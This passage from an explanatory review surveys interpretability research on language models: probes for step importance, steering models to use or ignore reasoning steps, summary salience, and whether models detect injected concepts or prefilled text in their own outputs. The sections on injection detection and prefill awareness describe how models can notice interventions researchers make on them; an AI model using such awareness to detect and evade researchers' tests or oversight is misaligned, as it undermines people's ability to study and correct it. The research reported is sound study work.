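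Predictors that used only the text did worse than the probes, including classifiers based on word counts, sentence embeddings or a smaller language model called ModernBERT. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at most 60% accurate, even when it could read the later steps. But it had no labelled examples to learn from, and it was prompted partly to judge whether later steps would still follow logically. A model can often fill a logical gap by itself, so Gemini may sometimes have judged the logic correctly but been marked wrong.

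The paper concludes that hidden states contain more information about importance than the text does. This can't be literally true, because a model computes its hidden states from the text. Its weights only make the information easier to extract. When a second model read the first model's solutions, probes on the second model's hidden states predicted the first model's labels about as accurately as probes on the first model's own hidden states. The probes' accuracy therefore does not seem to depend on the model having written the solution.

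Nikankin and colleagues also found that probes trained on two models usually classified a step the same way. Some of this agreement is inevitable because both probes were trained on the same labels. If each is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of steps.

The models seem to encode importance differently. The researchers learned a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's and applied the second model's probe to the mapped states. Accuracy on HARP was about 68% between DeepSeek models, but only 50% to 55% when they mapped other models' states to GPT-OSS-20B. The map may have lost the part of the states that the probe uses.

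### Position, length and other explanations

A probe could succeed by using surface features, for example if important steps tend to be longer or come later. Nikankin and colleagues measured each step's position and length, how many numbers and arithmetic symbols it contained, how much it repeated earlier steps or the question, and whether it used phrases such as "let me check". None of these correlated strongly with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all of them did better than guessing but much worse than the probe. The probe is therefore unlikely to rely on surface features in a simple way, although it could combine them in ways that a linear regression can't.

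Probes trained on labels from random-order deletion were still 75% to 83% accurate. This suggests that the original probes were not just recovering the method used to make their labels, which came from gradients inside the model. It also suggests that the order of deletion does not determine most labels, despite cases like the repeated formula. With random labels, accuracy fell to 50%. Probes on a network with random weights did better than guessing but worse than probes on the trained models, so some of the accuracy comes from simpler properties of the text.

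### Whether the model uses the signal

The main gap in this evidence is that it does not show whether the importance signal affects which steps the model relies on. Nikankin and colleagues intervened on the steps, but did not steer or erase the signal.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. They changed the numbers in each reasoning step slightly and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence. For example, if changing a step lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not, the score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The second comparison detects a step that could support the answer even though the earlier steps make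 it redundant.

They used the difference of means between high-scoring and low-scoring steps to steer models at steps containing planted errors. Steering towards use should make a model follow an error it had ignored, and steering away should make it ignore an error it had followed. For comparison, they used random vectors and directly changed the attention to the step. The table gives the percentage of answers on MATH problems that changed as intended, at the best layer for each method:

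| Model and test | Steering direction | Random vector | Changing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, towards use | 49.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, away from use | 69.2 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1, towards use | 14.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1, away from use | 54.2 | 47.9 | 35.4 |
| Nemotron, towards use | 59.5 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron, away from use | 56.3 | 44.6 | 42.7 |

The direction clearly affects Qwen-2.5. The evidence for steering away from a step is weaker in the other two models, where random vectors did nearly as well. The test of steering towards using a step counted any wrong answer as a success, even if it did not follow from the planted error.

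Another experiment used cases where a model wrote a correct check of its work but did not use it and gave a wrong answer. Steering at the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers. Hidden states can therefore influence whether a model uses a step. But Zhao, Sun and colleagues did not test whether their direction matches the signal Nikankin's probes detect, or whether models normally use that direction to choose between steps.

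### What models put first in a summary

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tested which information models treat as important to a reader by asking 13 models to summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They reasoned that a model with less space will drop the least important information first. The documents were abstracts of medical trials, sections of astrophysics and computational linguistics papers, and transcripts of meetings.

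For each type of document, the researchers compiled 10 to 21 questions, such as which condition a trial treated. They extracted the answer from the full document, split it into separate claims and calculated

score = number of those claims that the summary supports ÷ number of claims in the answer

If an answer contains four claims and a summary supports one, the score is 0.25. When a question scores high even in short summaries, the model prioritizes the information that answers it. For medical trials, the focus of the study and the condition scored well even in 10-word summaries, while the study design and statistical significance mainly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more.

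How often a topic came up did not by itself predict how much priority the models gave it. Only 40% of the trial abstracts discussed biological markers and 26% discussed adverse effects, but the models consistently included these topics when present. This counts against the idea that models just repeat what documents of a given type usually mention. It doesn't rule out statistical learning, because a model could have learned from human summaries that side effects deserve a mention. The researchers chose unusual summarising tasks to make this less likely.

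Each model chose claims fairly consistently. Over repeated runs, agreement was about 0.80 for medical trials and 0.75 for the other documents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different models also prioritized broadly similar information, and models from the same developer did not consistently agree more than others. Larger and newer models agreed more closely with GPT-4o mini.

When the researchers asked models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5, the ratings matched the summaries only loosely. The average rank correlation was 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. Part of the mismatch arose because the ratings varied between runs. GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.73 with each other and its summary scores at 0.98, and correcting for this variation raises the correlation between its ratings and summaries from 0.56 to about 0.66. The remaining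 mismatch suggests that asking a model what it considers important is an unreliable way to predict what it will include in a summary.

Eighteen human experts rated the same questions. Their ratings correlated with the models' summaries at 0.24 on average and 0.35 for the best model, which Trienes and colleagues describe as weak alignment. But the experts' ratings also correlated with each other at only 0.37 on average, with 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for medical trials, 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics. GPT-4o's stated ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53 on average, which is higher than the average correlation among the experts.

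The gap is clearest for medical trials, where the experts agreed fairly well but the best model's summaries correlated with their ratings at only 0.34. All three physicians gave statistical results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries gave a score equivalent to 2.5. However, the researchers did not ask the experts to write summaries, and people may also leave out information they say is important. The researchers also did not examine hidden states, so it is unknown whether the models represent a fact's importance to a reader or only reproduce habits of summarising.

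## Whether a model can tell if an output was its own

Each word a model writes becomes part of the text it processes, like the words the user typed. A user or developer can also write part of the model's reply in advance, which is called prefilling. The token for "bread" is the same whether the model chose it or somebody else inserted it. But the hidden states before the word may differ, because a model that is about to write "bread" probably already represents something about bread. A model could therefore check whether it wrote a word by comparing the word with its own earlier hidden states.

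*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell if an output was their own. Lindsey treats this ability as a form of introspection, which requires a model's report about its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state, not on rereading its output.

### A word the model did not choose

The user asks Claude to read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and say which word it thinks of. The researcher inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually says it was an accident.

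Claude could reach this verdict without consulting what it had been about to say. It could go back to the sentence, work out that "bread" was an unlikely reply and disown it. To separate the two explanations, Lindsey changed the earlier hidden states and left the text alone. His method was concept injection, which is steering with a vector that represents one concept. For "bread", the vector is

v = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about w") over 100 other words w

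where h is the hidden state just before the reply. He added a multiple of v to the hidden states at every token of the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned "bread" less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it.

He repeated this with 50 random sentence-word pairs. As a control, he injected the vector for a different word, which reduced disavowals less than the matching vector did. Injecting the matching vector into the user's follow-up question, after "bread" had already appeared, had no similar effect. He also measured whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. The paper shows the disavowal rates only in charts.

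The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. Many other Claude models showed it to some degree, but the paper reports each model's best result across all layers and five strengths of injection, which favours lucky results. If a model disowned the word 90% of the time whatever the researcher injected, the lowest rate across 50 settings with 50 trials each would typically be about 80% by chance. Lindsey compared each best result with the lower of two control rates, which probably corrects for only part of this bias.

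The results by layer also complicate the idea that Claude compares the word with the one it was about to say. In another experiment, Lindsey made the same request but let Claude reply freely. Opus 4.1 was best at naming the injected concept, while still able to copy the sentence, when he injected it about two-thirds of the way through the network. An injection there should therefore make Claude intend to reply "bread", but Claude accepted the prefilled "bread" only when the injection was slightly over halfway through. Perhaps the components that make the comparison come before the two-thirds point, so an injection there comes too late to affect them, as the correct sum did in the small arithmetic models.

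Another possible explanation involves no intention. Because the injection covered the whole sentence, Claude may have processed the sentence as though it were related to bread, and later judged from those altered states that "bread" was a reasonable reply. Claude's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy words without using their meaning. A better test would be to inject the concept only at the last token before the reply, where the model selects its word. On either explanation, Claude's verdict depends on hidden states it computed before the word appeared, as well as on the text.

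Lindsey did not trace the mechanism, but suggests that the comparison may rely on attention heads like the concordance heads Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to judge whether a banana is yellow.

### Asking about the injection directly

Lindsey also tested whether Claude could detect an injection. He told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Without the ordering requirement, Claude could have started writing about bread because of the steering and inferred the injection from its own words.

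At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Claude's production models never reported one. At the same strength, injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. To test whether Claude was claiming detections just to be able to talk about the concept, another prompt let it talk about any concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

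Naming the injected concept is not very surprising, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write "bread". Reporting that something is unusual requires more than this, because the text is the same in trials with and without an injection.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models:

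| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection and naming rates exclude incoherent replies, which became more common as the injections got stronger. There were so few control trials that the actual false alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

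The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words that had little to do with the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to write it.

Some of the apparent detection came from a general tendency to say yes. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. Even at a layer where this happened less, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect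 at that layer.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how often a model reports an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model during the first turn of a conversation and asked about it in the second. The model could therefore detect the injection only from stored states, as in the disowned-word experiment. It reported 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in a language model.

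### The anomaly detector in Gemma 3

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. With 500 concepts injected at layer 37 of 62, the model reported about 39% of them. They found a circuit that works in three steps:

1. By default, "gate" features in layers 45 to 61 promote the answer "No".
2. An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and each responds to deviations in a particular direction.
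3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

This mechanism resembles the known-entity circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name inhibits a default refusal. When Macar and colleagues reset the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, Gemma falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

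They tested identification separately, by starting Gemma's reply with a claim that it had detected a concept and letting it name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming the concept relies mostly on other components. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "Yes". If detection depended only on a vector v's dot product with a single direction d, at most one of v and its reverse, −v, could trigger it, because their dot products with d have opposite signs. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and steered along the difference between the two vectors, once in each direction. Gemma reported an injection both times in 23.3% of pairs.

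Gemma seems to acquire this ability after next-token training. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Later training can also hide the ability. With weaker injections, removing the direction behind Gemma's refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts.

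This circuit may not explain the disowned-word result. Switching off whole layers of attention had little effect on Gemma's detection of injections, but the mechanism Lindsey proposes for disowning a word relies on attention heads.

### The case against introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the evidence does not yet show introspection. It re-examines two kinds of experiment, injection detection and "biofeedback", but not the disowned-word test.

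In a biofeedback experiment, researchers label each sentence by measuring a model's hidden states along some direction. They then show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label a new one. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) took success at this as evidence that models can monitor their own states. But one of their directions came from a probe trained to recognise unethical actions, so a model could predict the label by judging the action in the sentence.

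To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The two Llama models they tested then did little better than always choosing the most common label. The researchers also re-examined an experiment in which a model had to predict whether its hidden states favoured a fact it had learned or a contradictory claim in the prompt. A probe given only the input vectors for two of the names did about as well as the models or better. For one set of labels, the probe was 57% accurate, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B.

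The shuffled labels are a good control for the shortcut, but they also make the task less natural. A model might fail to report an arbitrary direction because it never uses that direction, yet still be able to report whether it represents an action as wrong.

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition to their test of injection detection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its hidden states. When the only options were an injection or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B reported many real injections with few false alarms, but also reported injections in the gaslight condition. When they added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection". Gemma 3 27B mostly chose "no intervention", and Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported anything unusual. They conclude that these models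 may detect irregularities in general rather than changes to their internal states in particular.

They also argue that better controls would not be enough. A language model computes every answer from its hidden states, including its judgement of whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They say introspection in the strong sense is a second-order process, which takes as its input a representation of another computation in the same system. Showing that a model does this requires evidence about its mechanisms, such as a separate circuit with its own ways of failing, and the model's answers alone can't provide it. They describe the work on Gemma's circuit as an important first step, but say the circuit could be an ordinary anomaly detector.

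### What the earlier experiments can answer

Some earlier results help answer these objections. Trials with and without an injection use the same text, so any systematic difference between the responses must come from the altered states. Singh and colleagues accept this for the original test. Their gaslight prompt also puts a concept into the model's processing, but without an injection, and a model that can choose only between "injection" and "nothing" might reasonably pick "injection". The three-way test avoids this problem but requires the model to identify where an anomaly came from, which is harder than noticing one.

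Lederman and Mahowald had also tested the effect of an anomaly in the text. They replaced the "Ok" with which the model acknowledges the instructions in the original prompt with a concept word such as "Bread". Neither model reported an injection unless there was one. So these models don't treat every oddity in the text as an injection, although one stray word is much less disruptive than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

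A related objection, raised by Morris and Plunkett (2025) in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, is that an intervention could produce an accurate report without acting through the internal state being reported. They consider injection detection the strongest existing test against this, because a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection. The disowned-word test is more vulnerable to the objection, because its vector represents the very word that Claude has to judge.

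### Recognising inserted text without an injection

Outside these experiments, a model may recognise inserted text by its style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish detecting a prefill when asked from resisting it (drifting back towards the answer the model would otherwise have given). They found that a mismatch in style mainly affects detection, while a mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affects resistance. A model that refuses to continue a harmful prefill may be reacting to the harm without recognising that somebody else wrote the text.

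In an earlier summary of this work, *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues) described the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models, and said it rarely appears spontaneously in normal conversation. According to Lindsey, earlier studies of whether models recognise their own writing also gave mixed results. In one, the models chose whichever answer they rated best, regardless of who had written it.

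### An intended answer can still be false

Comparing a word with earlier hidden states could catch some factual errors. If a model assigns a high probability to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia but random sampling produces "Sydney", the comparison could detect the error. But it would miss any error that the model had rated as highly probable from the start, presumably including Claude 3.5 Haiku's incorrect attribution of a paper to Karpathy.

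A check of intention can nevertheless look like a check of truth if researchers insert the errors. Imagine a model that always gives its most probable answer and gets 750 of 1,000 questions right (the numbers are invented). A perfect check of intention accepts all 1,000 answers, so its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5. Now suppose researchers replace 100 answers at random with wrong ones that the model would not have given. This leaves 675 right answers and 225 of the model's own errors, and the check rejects only the 100 inserted errors. Counting ties as half, its AUROC rises to

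(100 + ½ × 225)/325 = 0.65

If all the errors were inserted ones, it would be 1.0, even though the check never compares an answer with the facts.

This may partly explain why Gemma 3 rejected GPT-4o's wrong answers more readily than its own, and it could also have helped the models that Chen and colleagues tested recover from planted mistakes.
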